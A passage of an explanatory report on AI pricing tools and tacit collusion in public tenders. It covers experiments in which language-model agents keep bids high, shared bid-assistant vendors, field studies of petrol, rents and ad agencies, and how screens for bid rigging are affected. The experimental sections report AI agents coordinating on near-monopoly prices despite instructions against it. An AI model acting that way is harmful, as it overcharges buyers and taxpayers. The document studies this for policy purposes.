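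Telling agents not to collude might help. When Keppo and colleagues gave two patient GPT-5-mini agents this instruction, the price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, close to cost. But in experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while an outside enforcement mechanism did. Firms also have little reason to add such an instruction, and buyers couldn't easily check whether they had.

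### From the laboratory to a tender

Field data exist for older pricing software in markets such as petrol retailing, but Keppo and colleagues note that language-model agents are too new for there to be public data on their prices. Any conclusion about tenders therefore depends on how closely the experiments resemble real tenders.

In the market that Fish, Keppo and Lee all used, a firm that undercuts its rival gains only some of the rival's customers. When two sellers both charge the monopoly price, the best undercut raises a firm's profit by about 22%, whereas in a tender with two bidders it doubles the profit. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested agents in a market where the cheapest seller gets every sale, as in a lowest-price tender. Prices were lower than in the first kind of market but still high. Buyers kept only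 15% of the gains from trade, compared with 95% in the same kind of market when agents saw summaries of their own results and updated their prices less often. In a single run with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, two agents posted the highest allowed price in almost every round.

High prices in this market didn't always last against a capable rival. When an ordinary learning algorithm kept its price just below a language-model agent's, the agent earned 29% of the profit over 300 rounds and abandoned its high price after about 200. One bidder with such software, or with an alert manager, could break up coordination among the rest.

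Tenders also happen less often than rounds in an experiment, and the same firms don't always return. Suppose firms discount future money at 8% a year. If a town re-lets its mowing contract every four years, δ is at most 0.74, so five firms couldn't keep the price high even if they were all certain to bid again. Three firms could, but only if they were more than 90% sure of meeting again on the same terms. With monthly tenders, discounting hardly matters, and five firms would need to be just over 80% sure. School coach routes and road repairs come closest to these conditions, particularly where few firms are within reach. In Currier's data, the median American road auction had three bidders.

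Jobs in an experiment are identical, but real ones vary in size, and a large contract makes undercutting more tempting. If a contract is K times the usual size, undercutting gains K times as much today while the future loss stays the same. High bids then last only if

K ≤ δ/((1 − δ)(n − 1))

Five firms with a discount factor of 0.9 cannot coordinate at the full price on a contract more than 2.25 times the usual size, and would have to accept a lower margin on it. Costs also vary, so a low bid may come from a firm with an idle crew. Keppo and colleagues have a formula for sellers who notice an undercut only some of the time. For a lowest-price tender in which n firms notice an undercut with probability ρ, it gives a minimum discount factor of (n − 1)/(n − 1 + ρ). With five firms, the minimum is 0.89 if they notice half of all undercuts, compared with 0.8 if they notice every one.

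The agents in these experiments set prices themselves, but in most bidding software a person still approves the price. That approval doesn't necessarily protect the buyer. A manager who wins half the tenders by bidding the recommended 5% above cost sees a healthy business and has no reason to object. On the other hand, staff usually know when a rival is short of work, and many will cut a recommended price to win a job they need. No experiment has yet had people approve each AI-recommended bid.

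### What buyers publish

Some of this evidence suggests that buyers should keep bids secret after the award. In the gentler market, hiding each agent's price from the other roughly halved the index that Bichler and colleagues use to measure how far prices exceed the competitive level. Replacing the detailed history with a summary had about the same effect, and doing both lowered prices further. Each case had only five runs, and results varied widely from run to run.

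Hiding rivals' prices doesn't always keep prices competitive, even in laboratory experiments. Bichler and colleagues also paired two differently designed agents in the winner-takes-all market, where the price ceiling was 0.36 and competitive prices were at most about 0.11. The final price averaged 0.36 when both agents could see each other's prices and 0.26 when only one could. The agent without this information still learned from its own sales that high prices worked, and its prices rose and fell with its rival's. These results also came from single runs.

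If a buyer withheld only the losing bids, firms could still detect undercutting. When five firms have all been bidding the same high price, a lower winning price shows that one of them has undercut the rest. Losing bids matter mainly for raising prices, since a firm can bid high and lose to show the others what price it wants. To hide undercutting, the buyer would have to conceal both the winning price, which is the figure taxpayers most need, and the price scores. Under the scoring rule from the introduction, a firm that bid £125,000 and got 32 of the 40 price points can work out that the lowest bid was £100,000.

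Keeping winning bids secret has other drawbacks. Losing bidders already complain about thin feedback, and a firm that never learns the winning price can't discover that its software overestimates costs. Newcomers lose their best guide to what a job is worth, while established firms have years of experience. Journalists and investigators lose records they could use to look for bid rigging. If firms use algorithms that learn by trial and error, Banchio and Skrzypacz's result suggests that hiding the winning bid could raise prices.

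A delay would keep most of the benefits of publication. If buyers gave the full bids to the competition authority at once but published them d tenders later, a firm that undercut its rivals could win d contracts before they had proof. With n firms, high bids would then last only if the discount factor δ satisfied δ^d ≥ 1 − 1/n. For five firms with monthly tenders and a one-year delay, the minimum discount factor rises from 0.8 to 0.98. The real effect would be smaller, because rivals would notice that they had stopped winning. A firm that normally wins a fifth of contracts has only about a 7% chance of losing 12 in a row, so its manager would probably suspect something within the year.

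## One vendor serving competing bidders

In most of the laboratory experiments, pricing agents could learn about their rivals only from past prices and sales. A vendor that sells to several bidders in one tender may know far more, because its clients enter their costs and draft prices in its software before the deadline. The vendor could pool its clients' private data, use the same rule to recommend prices to all of them, or steer those prices towards its own aim. It could do any of these without the others, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the rest.

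### From one client's upload to a rival's bid

Suppose firms A and B use the same bid assistant and compete for a contract to maintain a town's parks. Firm A uploads its wage rates and old bids, and enters a draft price of £70,000.

If the vendor pools data from competing clients A and B, A's records help the software estimate B's chance of winning at each price. B may learn only that firms like A tend to add 12% to their costs. In the worst case, B learns that it has to beat A's bid of £70,000. A tool that retrieves only public award records can't reveal either, because it uses prices that buyers have already published and both firms can look up. Clients' confidential records also contain losing bids, cost breakdowns and, until the deadline, sealed bids.

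A one-way leak can cost the buyer a good deal. In the introduction's model with two bidders, a firm with cost c bids (1 + c)/2, and the buyer pays 0.67 on average. Suppose the software shows B what A is about to bid, and B bids a penny less whenever it can still make a profit. The buyer then pays about what A bid, whoever wins, which averages 0.75. The leak halves A's chance of winning at every price it might sensibly choose, so A's best bid stays the same even if it suspects the leak. A's average profit falls from 0.17 to 0.08, and B's rises from 0.17 to 0.29. If both firms could see each other's costs, the lower-cost firm would bid just under the other's cost, and the price would average 0.67 again. So in this model, a vendor that sold better competitor data to its higher-paying clients would harm the buyer more than one that gave every client all its data, at least if the firms bid against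 each other only once.

Pooling also makes prices move together. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, compared a market that allows a common vendor's software to respond to rivals' private circumstances with one that forbids it. Allowing it made each seller's price more sensitive to changes in rivals' demand and prices more correlated across sellers.

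A vendor could keep every client's records apart but recommend the same 15% margin to all of them. No client's bid would then reflect anything another client uploaded. But if five clients with similar costs all accept the recommendation, the buyer loses the discount it would get if their margins differed, as can also happen when firms take their prices from the same base model.

Steering requires only that the vendor can see who is bidding. It could recommend a bid of £70,000 to firm A and £75,000 to firm B, then give firm B the lower figure in the next town. Neither firm would see the other's data or know that the two recommendations were connected.

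### What pays the vendor

Whether a vendor would want to push prices up depends on how it makes its money. Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, modelled a vendor that charges a fixed fee for software that can follow changes in demand better than firms can. In this model, the vendor loses money by building a high margin into the software, even though it knows that competitors may buy the same software and would all earn more if they all charged more.

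An example with invented numbers shows why. It uses the formulas in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025), a later version of the theory with many firms. Each firm's product costs 20 to make. A firm that charges p when its rivals charge P on average sells a − p + 0.5P units, where a is 130 in half of its markets and 70 in the other half. Firms without software can't tell the two kinds of market apart.

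| | Price where demand is strong | Price where demand is weak | Average price | Profit per market, before the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 80 | 80 | 80 | 3,600 |
| Each firm designs its own | 100 | 60 | 80 | 4,000 |
| One vendor supplies all | 110 | 50 | 80 | 4,050 |
| The vendor adds 10 to every price | 120 | 60 | 90 | 4,300 |

In the last row the clients earn the most, but the vendor earns less. A firm that refused the software could charge 82.50 everywhere, attract customers from its expensive rivals and earn 3,906, compared with 3,600 when the rivals' prices average 80. A firm will pay no more for the software than it gains by having it, and raising the average price by 10 cuts that gain from 450 to 394. So the vendor leaves the average price unchanged and makes prices vary more with demand, which raises its clients' profit without helping firms that stay out. Customers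 buy the same amount on average as they would if each firm had designed its own software, but spend about 1% more. Harrington found that this harm grows as products become more alike, and bids to mow the same park offer nearly identical services.

A client told to charge 110 would do better at 102.50, so it needs a reason to comply. In Harrington and Ortner's model, the vendor refuses further service to any firm that ignores a recommendation. Vendors of bidding software say that a person picks the final price, and a contract term that punished clients for changing the recommended price would be a clear warning sign. Harrington's work on this subject is careful, but a defendant in a lawsuit over such software had retained him. According to the papers, nobody connected with the litigation funded or reviewed them.

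The reassuring result about average prices is also rather fragile. In an earlier draft, *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition* (2020), Harrington concluded that outsourced pricing reduced competition even when only one firm in a market adopted it. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* (2025), Harrington accepts that a vendor may sometimes have a reason to recommend excessive prices without its clients' support or even their knowledge.

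In tenders, the vendor's incentives depend mostly on how it charges. Harrington assumes a fixed fee partly because a vendor that took a share of competitors' profits could act as a cartel manager. Suppose a bid assistant charges 1% of the value of each contract its clients win. If all five bidders are clients, the vendor collects 1% whoever wins, and every extra £1,000 on the winning price earns it £10. With a flat subscription, the vendor has to please clients who judge the software by how often they win. If only one bidder is a client, the vendor pleases it by helping it underbid the others. If all five are clients, the vendor can't raise their average win rate, so it can make them better off only by cutting the cost of preparing bids or by raising the price. Its ability to raise prices is still limited if some firm would refuse the software and underbid its clients, and if those clients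 can leave when they start losing. If clients are on three-year contracts, that limit might not affect the vendor for some time.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Field evidence comes from other markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how margins changed after software for setting petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. Nobody had published which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices, and found most of them around the time the software arrived. Because stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, they used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at one station.

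Assad and colleagues compared gas stations with and without a local rival to separate better pricing from weaker competition. Pricing software that merely responds faster to demand should help a station with no rival too. In the 2020 version of their paper, adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only where there was competition. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. In the later version, margins in markets with three stations also rose only when all of them had adopted.

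This is good evidence that something happens between rivals that both use software, but it doesn't show what. The stations might have used one vendor with a common rule, or their programs might have learned not to undercut each other, as in the laboratory. The researchers inferred adoption from price patterns, which don't show whose product a station bought, and they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand. Two of them discuss the possibility that a supplier connects the firms that adopt its software in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023).

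### Apartment rents in the United States

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, could distinguish between vendors of rent-setting software. They used press releases, archived surveys and social media profiles to identify by hand which management companies used the software, and matched this to rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used it, almost all of them through YieldStar or LRO. RealPage owned YieldStar and bought LRO in December 2017. The US Justice Department later sued RealPage and settled in November 2025.

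They first looked at a recession. Software that only makes pricing more responsive should cut rents faster in a downturn and fill more flats, whereas coordinating landlords would hold rents up. In 2008–2010, buildings with the software cut rents and filled more flats than similar buildings without it. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged more and had more empty flats. The software therefore improved pricing in both periods.

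Coordination is harder to isolate, because in a boom it also leads to higher rents and more vacancies. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore compared neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same product, its users charged more and had lower occupancy. As adoption spreads, better pricing alone should make rents and occupancy rise or fall together. The share of buildings using the other product had no detectable effect. Rising costs could also raise rents and lower occupancy, so they estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. They then tested whether the rents fitted better with each landlord maximising its own profit or with users of the same product maximising their joint profit. Before the acquisition, joint profit fitted better for both products. They found no significant sign of coordination between users of different products, and the result for the merged company was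 inconclusive.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the extra markup at $25 a month per flat, across about 4.2 million flats. That comes to roughly $1.3 billion a year, though the paper's total is $1.5 billion. They never had access to the software, and they say they can't explain how the coordination came about or tell whether it was legal. Their test shows only which of two descriptions of landlords' behaviour is better, and both could be wrong.

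Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, predicts that users' average prices rise with the number of users only if the firms coordinated their decisions to adopt. If they adopted independently, the average shouldn't depend on the number of users. Rents did rise with adoption, so either landlords coordinated their adoption, RealPage's software did something the theory doesn't predict for an independent vendor, or costs rose most where the software was popular.

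Critics have offered another explanation for the numbers. An article on PYMNTS, drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, points out that apartment buildings have a fixed number of flats and are usually nearly full. A landlord with few empty flats can't take many tenants from a rival that raises its rent, so landlords gain little by coordinating. That may be why the estimate is as small as $25. The article also notes that a landlord may, without any coordination, leave a flat empty in the hope of a better tenant next month. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a later preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), starts from the point that pooled information can change prices even when every firm acts for itself.

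A second American estimate is not fully independent of the first. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination, but it took its measures of renters' sensitivity to rent from Calder-Wang and Kim, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024). By those measures, a typical building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses 4.8% of its demand, but only 1.9% if every building does the same. That gap makes coordination profitable, and an error in it would affect both estimates.

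### Agencies that bid for rival advertisers

Advertising is the closest parallel to a shared bid assistant. Search engines auction the space beside their results, and many advertisers leave the bidding to agencies, which may bid for several competitors in the same auction. *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2019) gives a simple example with one advertising slot, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Three advertisers would bid 4, 3 and 1. If each has its own agency, the winner pays 3. If the first two share an agency, it can hold back the bid of 3, and the winner pays 1.

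When an auction sells several slots, the agency can save its clients money without any of them losing a place. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) gives a theoretical analysis of this. In one of its examples, five advertisers compete for four slots under the rules Google used, and one agency bids for the advertisers that come first and third. The agency lowers the third advertiser's bid just enough to keep third place. The independent firm in second place pays the bid below its own, so it now pays less. Because second place is a better deal, that firm bids less for the top slot, and the agency's other client pays less too. The search engine's revenue falls from 96 to 86, and half of the loss comes from the independent firm's lower payment. An outsider who didn't know what the clients were willing to pay couldn't distinguish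 these bids from competitive ones. Competition between several agencies reduces the loss in some cases, but in others it makes bidding unstable.

Decarolis and Rovigatti tested how concentrating bidding in fewer agencies affected Google's revenue, using data on nearly 40 million keyword auctions from 2014 to 2017. Seven agency networks handled most large advertisers' bidding. Software sorted the keywords into markets by their meaning and by which advertisers bid on them. The researchers used 21 acquisitions and two sales of agencies, which changed how concentrated bidding was in each market for reasons that had little to do with that market. The average rise in concentration, 245 points on the standard index, reduced Google's revenue by 11.3%. Merging two agencies that each had 11% of a market would cause a rise of about that size.

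The fall came from lower prices per click, with no sign that agencies bid on fewer keywords. But a larger agency may hold back bids, divide keywords among its clients, bargain harder, or bid more skilfully because it has more data, and the study can't separate these effects. The estimate is also short-run. Google has since raised minimum prices and reduced the number of slots, possibly in response, and the American Economic Association notes that platforms were considering their own bidding tools so that advertisers could bypass the agencies. Decarolis and Rovigatti see some merit in buyers gaining power against a dominant seller, but in a public tender the bidders are the sellers and the taxpayer pays.

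### From writing bids to pricing them

Most bid assistants mainly write text, and none of this evidence concerns text. A drafting tool doesn't set prices, so it can't raise them. It could still do harm if the vendor pooled its clients' documents, because A's carefully developed method for covering staff sickness might appear in B's answer. In the earlier scoring example, five quality points were worth up to about £14,000 on a £100,000 job. A would lose that advantage, and the buyer would get a better paragraph from B without any improvement in the work.

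If the same product also sets prices, the advertising example applies fairly directly. Suppose three bidders have costs drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the lowest bidder receives the second-lowest bid, so each firm bids its cost. The buyer pays 0.5 on average. If two of the three leave their bids to one agent that submits only the cheaper client's, the buyer pays 0.58 on average. The client whose bid the agent drops would have lost anyway, so it needs no compensation. The buyer's loss doesn't depend on the firms meeting again, because the arrangement doesn't rely on a threat of retaliation.

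This requires an agent that controls both bids and acts for its clients as a group. A bid assistant whose users edit the recommended price does not fully control their bids. The studies of rents and petrol measured outcomes regardless of whether staff followed the recommendations, so they can't show how much human review helps. The incentives also differ, since a landlord that charges too much loses a few tenants while a bidder loses the whole job. Contractors, like landlords, have limited capacity. If the other local firms have full order books, they couldn't take the work anyway, so a vendor would gain little by keeping them from bidding low.

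The consultancy magazine ThinkSet argues that rival vendors and customised settings limit the danger, because a competing developer can undercut one whose prices are too high and two clients of the same vendor may have different goals. The rent study supports the first point, since coordination seemed to occur only among users of the same product. Customisation protects the buyer only if firms change the default settings.

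### What vendors promise

GovDash and Galorath promise to keep each customer's data separate, but these promises are the companies' own descriptions of their products. In June 2024, RealPage made a narrower claim, quoted by Calder-Wang and Kim, that its LRO and YieldStar databases had no access to each other. The study's data fit that claim, since the acquisition had no detectable effect on rents in places where it joined more buildings under one owner. But the claim doesn't cover what happened among the many landlords using the same product, which is where the study found signs of coordination.

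A vendor that promises not to train its model on clients' files could still average their winning margins into a default setting. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, considers it unrealistic that a client could work out its rivals' data from recommended prices, because the training is too complex. That is plausible for software trained on thousands of hotel rooms, but much less so for bridge repairs in one county. If only two local firms use the tool, the average margin of "other clients in your area" is the other firm's margin.

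A buyer or a cautious client would want to know whether the software uses one client's prices, even in averages, to advise another, whether the vendor's staff can see draft bids before the deadline, and whether the recommendation changes if another client is bidding for the same job.

### Walls, data limits and audits

Keeping clients' data separate addresses leaks between them. For tenders, the most valuable safeguard would be to keep each firm's draft prices from other clients until the buyer has opened the bids, when the prices are much less useful to rivals. The vendor would lose little by doing this, since the software can help a firm price a job without knowing what another is about to bid.

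A broader ban on using clients' private data would make the software less accurate, because it relies partly on pooled records, and small firms with few past bids of their own would lose the most. Harrington objects in a 2025 article that proposed remedies overlook such benefits and might not prevent the harm. Several American cities have already restricted the data that rent-setting software may use, but the theory suggests that such rules would leave much of the harm in place. The vendor in Harrington's model sets 110 and 50 without using any rival's confidential data, because the extra swing comes from designing one tool for many competitors. A tool that retrieves only public records can still give every bidder the same 15%.

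Audits can examine the rule and the aim behind it. Harrington (2026) proposes feeding the software the same market conditions with different numbers of clients. If prices rise with the number of clients under most conditions, the vendor has probably designed the software for firms that agreed to use it. An auditor could test a bid assistant similarly by entering one job and one set of costs, first as the only client bidding and then with four other test accounts bidding for the same contract. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the auditor would have to repeat the test. If the recommended margin typically varies by 3 percentage points, detecting a 1-point increase reliably takes about 140 runs of each version, which software could complete in an afternoon. The auditor would also want to know what the vendor told the software to maximise and how the vendor charges. The test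 needs the vendor's cooperation or a legal order, and the vendor can change the software afterwards.

A buyer could instead forbid a vendor to advise more than one bidder on price in the same tender, or look more closely when two bidders report using the same pricing tool. The ban would stop pooling, a shared rule and steering in that tender. But in a trade with five bidders and two or three good products, it would leave some firms without one, probably the smaller firms that signed up last. If those firms then didn't bid, the buyer could lose more than it saved.

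## Tests for bid rigging and how shared tools confuse them

Competition authorities discover most cartels because a member confesses in return for a lighter penalty or a customer complains. Over the past two decades they have also begun to search bid data with screens, which are statistical tests that flag bids or markets for investigation as possible bid rigging. Screens detect patterns that firms bidding separately would rarely produce. Firms that price with the same software don't bid entirely separately, so honest tenders can now show some of these patterns. The resulting false alarms are most common in screens that use only the prices in one tender and much less common in screens that track who wins over many tenders.

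### Identical bids

The simplest screen is a search for identical prices. In the 1950s, firms colluding over asphalt contracts in Oklahoma submitted the same bid, according to *Public procurement cartels*, by Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues. In 1961, soon after American courts sentenced makers of electrical equipment for rigging bids, President Kennedy's Executive Order 10936 required federal agencies to report identical bids to the Attorney General. President Reagan revoked the order in 1983 on the ground that the reports were ineffective at uncovering violations. A ring can avoid this screen by adding a few dollars to each losing bid.

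Identical bids can even occur in the tenders with the lowest prices. Ishii (2008), in *Collusion in Repeated Procurement Auction*, studied 139 road-paving auctions in Ibaraki, a Japanese city that rejected bids below a published floor. In 123 of them, the winner bid about 93% of the city's price ceiling. In 13 others, every firm bid exactly the floor, around 80% of the ceiling, and a lottery decided the winner. One of two particular firms took part in most of these 13 auctions, and Ishii suspects that a ring was punishing outsiders. If so, a search for identical bids would have flagged the auctions in which the city paid least and missed those in which the ring kept prices high. No authority had brought a case against the firms.

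Two firms using the same bid assistant would submit the same price if they both accepted its cost estimate and default margin. Firms that enter their own wages and overheads will rarely submit the same price unless a known price floor or ceiling leads them all to it, as in the Japanese lotteries.

### The spread of bids and the gap below them

Rigged bids tend to bunch together because a ring that wants a high price has to raise its lowest bid but can't raise its highest much without alarming the buyer. Investigators measure the spread by dividing the standard deviation of the bids by their average. In *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, Huber and Imhof (2019) did this for 584 Swiss road-construction tenders. About half dated from the years when four cartels were operating, and the rest from after the cartels had collapsed or come under investigation. The spread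 averaged 3.4% in the rigged tenders and 8.1% in the competitive ones.

A ring also has to make sure that the right firm wins, so the others submit cover bids, which are meant to lose. *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026), a paper on public procurement by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a demolition contractor that sent a rival its pricing document with the instruction to "go some 8% to 10% above this". Cover bids have to be clearly higher than the winning bid but can be close to each other. The second screen therefore divides the difference between the two lowest bids by the average difference between neighbouring bids. This normalised gap averaged 2.2 in the rigged Swiss tenders and 1.0 in the competitive ones.

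The same two measures changed in Okinawa, where Japan's competition authority punished 152 construction firms in 2006. On the largest contracts, the spread rose from an average of 1.5% before the investigation to 5.6% after the penalties, and the normalised gap fell from 4.7 to 1.0 (Huber, Imhof and Ishii, 2022, *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels*).

An invented example shows how a shared cost estimate affects these measures. Five firms bid for a contract that costs about £90,000 to carry out.

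| Tender | Bids (£ thousand) | Spread | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates, honest | 92, 96, 101, 106, 115 | 8.8% | 0.7 |
| Rigged | 112, 117, 118, 119, 120 | 2.7% | 2.5 |
| All five share an estimate, honest | 98, 100, 101, 103, 105 | 2.7% | 1.1 |
| Four share an estimate, one doesn't, honest | 93, 100, 101, 103, 105 | 4.5% | 2.3 |

For the honest firms with separate estimates, the average bid is 102 and the standard deviation is 9.0, so the spread is 8.8%. Their two lowest bids differ by 4, and the average step from one bid to the next is 5.75, so the normalised gap is 0.7.

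The spread of bids can't distinguish a rigged tender from one in which every bidder used the same estimate. This problem exists even without AI. After Oklahoma published its cost estimates, a screen based on spread would have rated the state's road contractors as more suspicious, although the state was getting a better deal.

The gap still distinguishes the two cases, because firms that share an estimate have no reason to leave room below their bids. But both screens fail in the last row of the table, where four firms accept an estimate that is somewhat too high and a fifth makes its own estimate and wins easily. This is healthy competition, yet the fifth firm looks like the designated winner of a ring and the other four look like its helpers.

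A single tender is weak evidence of rigging. If five honest bids are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, the normalised gap is 2.5 or more about 5% of the time. Averaging over many tenders with the same bidders removes most of this chance variation, but not a pattern that the software reproduces every time.

### Comparing bids with costs

An honest firm's losing bid reflects what the job would cost it, while a cover bid only has to be high enough to lose. The economists Robert Porter and Douglas Zona built a test on this difference in 1993, using road-paving auctions on Long Island. As Ishii summarises it, they already knew which firms had colluded. They estimated how cost factors, such as the share of a firm's capacity already in use, affected its chance of submitting the lowest bid, and how the same factors affected the order of the losing bids. The two sets of estimates agreed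 for the competitive firms but not for the colluding ones. A firm with idle crews should bid less than a firm with a full order book whether or not either of them wins, but the colluding firms' bids didn't follow this pattern.

Bidders that share an assistant will usually pass this test if they enter their own wages, overheads and workload. If they all accept the software's default figures, costs no longer explain either who wins or how the losers rank, so the test finds no difference. The false alarm again comes when one bidder prices from its real costs and the rest rely on defaults. That bidder's costs then help decide who wins, while the order of the others is more or less arbitrary.

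Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye proposed two further conditions in 2003 and tested them on highway contracts in the American Midwest. An investigator first predicts each firm's bid from its own and its rivals' costs, using measures such as distance from the site and current workload. The first condition, independence, is that the unexplained part of one firm's bid should be unrelated to the unexplained part of another's. The second, exchangeability, is that a firm should respond to a rival's costs in the same way whoever the rival is. If a competitor ten miles from the site makes a firm bid 2% lower, any other competitor ten miles away should have the same effect. A ring member breaks this condition because it needn't worry about a nearby firm that has agreed to lose.

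A shared assistant directly undermines the independence test, because any error in it moves its users' bids together. Honest bidders' prices are already correlated, as the Ethereum data showed, so an investigator can't treat zero correlation as normal. The exchangeability test is more robust, because software that draws only on public records is unlikely to treat a fellow client differently from any other competitor. It may still do so by accident if one rival has left far more award records than another. But if a vendor pools its clients' data or steers their prices, clients will respond to each other differently than to outsiders, and a buyer would want the test to flag that.

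These tests also have weaknesses unrelated to software. They need cost data on each firm, and collecting them can alert a cartel. Huber and colleagues also cite earlier work in which such tests missed much of the rigging by a known cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino, where simple measures of spread and gap did considerably better.

### Who wins the close contests

Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, found that in Japanese procurement very few losing bids come close to the winning one. This is odd because a winner with no rival bid just above its own could have charged more. Suppose a firm whose costs are 90 bids 100 in a hundred tenders and wins 30 of them, for a total profit of 300. If it would still have won 29 with bids of 102, its profit would have been 348. A firm seeking its own profit would eventually notice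 this and raise its price. In a bidding ring, near-ties are missing because the losers bid well above the agreed winner.

In its extreme forms, the pattern this test detects is inconsistent with competition whatever the bidders know, even if they share information. A shared estimate therefore does not explain the pattern, and should instead produce more near-ties, as in the third row of the table. The lone outsider in the fourth row does leave a gap, but if it keeps winning by £7,000 it has reason to bid higher, and the gap should shrink as it learns. However, the test assumes that firms pursue profit competently. A company that accepts its software's prices without checking them might bid lower than necessary for years, and would fail the test without having made an agreement with anyone.

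Researchers have also tested for collusion using repeated bidding in Japan's national construction auctions. If every bid exceeded a secret ceiling price, officials announced the lowest bid and asked the same firms to bid again at once. *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2014) examined about 42,000 auctions from 2003 to 2006, roughly a fifth of which went to a second round. It focused on those in which the two lowest opening bids differed by no more than 1% of the ceiling price. If the two firms were competing, each should have been about equally likely to bid lower in the second round, but the firm that had been lowest stayed lowest in about 97.5% of cases. When the second- and third-lowest bidders were equally close, they swapped places 49% of the time. From these patterns, the paper identified 691 firms whose bidding was inconsistent with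 competition. Those firms had won about a sixth of the contracts.

A shared tool could imitate part of this pattern. If its rule for a second round is to cut every price by 3%, opening bids of 100.0 and 100.4 become 97.0 and 97.4, and the lowest bidder stays lowest every time. But the rule would also keep the second and third firms in order. In the Japanese data, those two firms were about as likely to swap places as not, which fits a ring that chooses the winner but not the order of the losing bids.

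The same reasoning works without second rounds. *Using Close Bids to Detect Cartels in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2019) compares firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. Under competition the two groups should look alike, because very small differences decide such contests. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes the result for Ohio school milk in the 1980s, when dairies around Cincinnati had agreed to let each keep its existing customers. Around Cincinnati, about 80% of narrow winners already held the contract, compared with about 20% of narrow losers. Elsewhere in Ohio the figures were roughly 50% and 43%.

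Shared software probably distorts this screen less than the others. An estimating error common to all the bidders shifts every price without favouring whoever held the contract last year. The most likely distortion would come from an assistant that looks up the current contractor's old price and suggests a bid just below it. That would create too many narrow wins for challengers, the opposite of what the Cincinnati dairies did. The screen also needs a lot of data, and a town that lets one mowing contract every four years will never have enough close finishes to compare.

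### Wording and file data

Investigators also compare the documents, because writing several convincing bids is tedious and a ring member who has to lose may just copy the winner's bid. Cérebro, the screening system of Brazil's competition authority, searches for overlapping text and similar file metadata as well as suspicious prices, according to the CMA. Fazekas and colleagues mention identical mistakes and a common author of the bidding documents as traces of a cartel that are hard to find automatically.

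Bid assistants have made overlapping text much weaker evidence of bid rigging, and shared mistakes are weaker evidence too. If two models misread the same ambiguous clause, both bids may include the price of a fence that the buyer never asked for, even though nobody copied anything. An investigator can estimate how much similarity to expect by giving the tender documents to the common assistants several times and comparing the drafts. If rival bids are no more alike than these drafts, their similarity is not suspicious.

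Some traces still point to contact between people. One firm's draft may contain the other's address, the name of its foreman or a detail from a site visit that only the other made. Two files may list the same author or show that the same computer saved them minutes apart. But investigators have to know how the software works, because a vendor's export function could stamp the same template name and author field on every client's document. If one firm's private method turns up in another's bid, a vendor that serves both may have leaked it.

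### How accurate the screens are

Researchers have used machine learning to combine the screens. They train a program on tenders labelled as rigged or competitive to learn which combinations of spread, gap and other measures go with rigging, then test it on tenders it hasn't seen. On the Swiss data, Huber and Imhof's programs classified 84% of tenders correctly. Their combination of several algorithms wrongly flagged 15% of the competitive tenders and missed 17% of the rigged ones. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a tender lowered false alarms to about 10% of competitive tenders, but the programs then missed about 30% of the rigged ones.

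Accuracy for Okinawa was higher still, at 88% to 97%, but the top figure is inflated. It came from a version that used the number of bidders and the contract value as well as prices. After the scandal, the prefecture had raised the usual number of invited firms on its largest contracts from 14 to 21, so the program could identify the competitive period partly from the rule change. With prices alone, accuracy was about 89%.

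Huber and colleagues then trained the programs in one country and tested them in the other. When trained on Swiss data and tested on Japanese data, the combination of algorithms got 82% to 87% right, but the random forest, a widely used algorithm, got only about 60% right on its own. Some versions of the combination wrongly flagged 30% of Okinawa's competitive tenders. Japanese price ceilings and floors keep all bids within a narrow range, so honest Japanese bids resemble rigged Swiss ones.

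Hermstrüwer and Imhof found the same effect with nearly 30,000 bids from six jurisdictions. Programs trained on foreign data classified almost 90% of Finnish bids correctly, but raised a great many false alarms in Japan and did worse than chance on Ohio's milk contracts. Like the Japanese rules, a shared assistant narrows the spread of honest bids. These programs learned from cartels that operated before firms had such assistants, and nobody appears to have measured the programs' error rates on tenders where competitors used the same assistant to set prices.

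Huber and colleagues corrected for the difference between countries by subtracting each country's average from every measure, which brought accuracy back to about 90%. An authority could do the same for a trade that has adopted a common tool, and look for tenders that are unusual by the trade's new standards. The correction works only if the trade has a reasonable mix of honest and rigged tenders, as the study's data did. If a ring controls every tender in the county, subtracting the average also removes the evidence of rigging.

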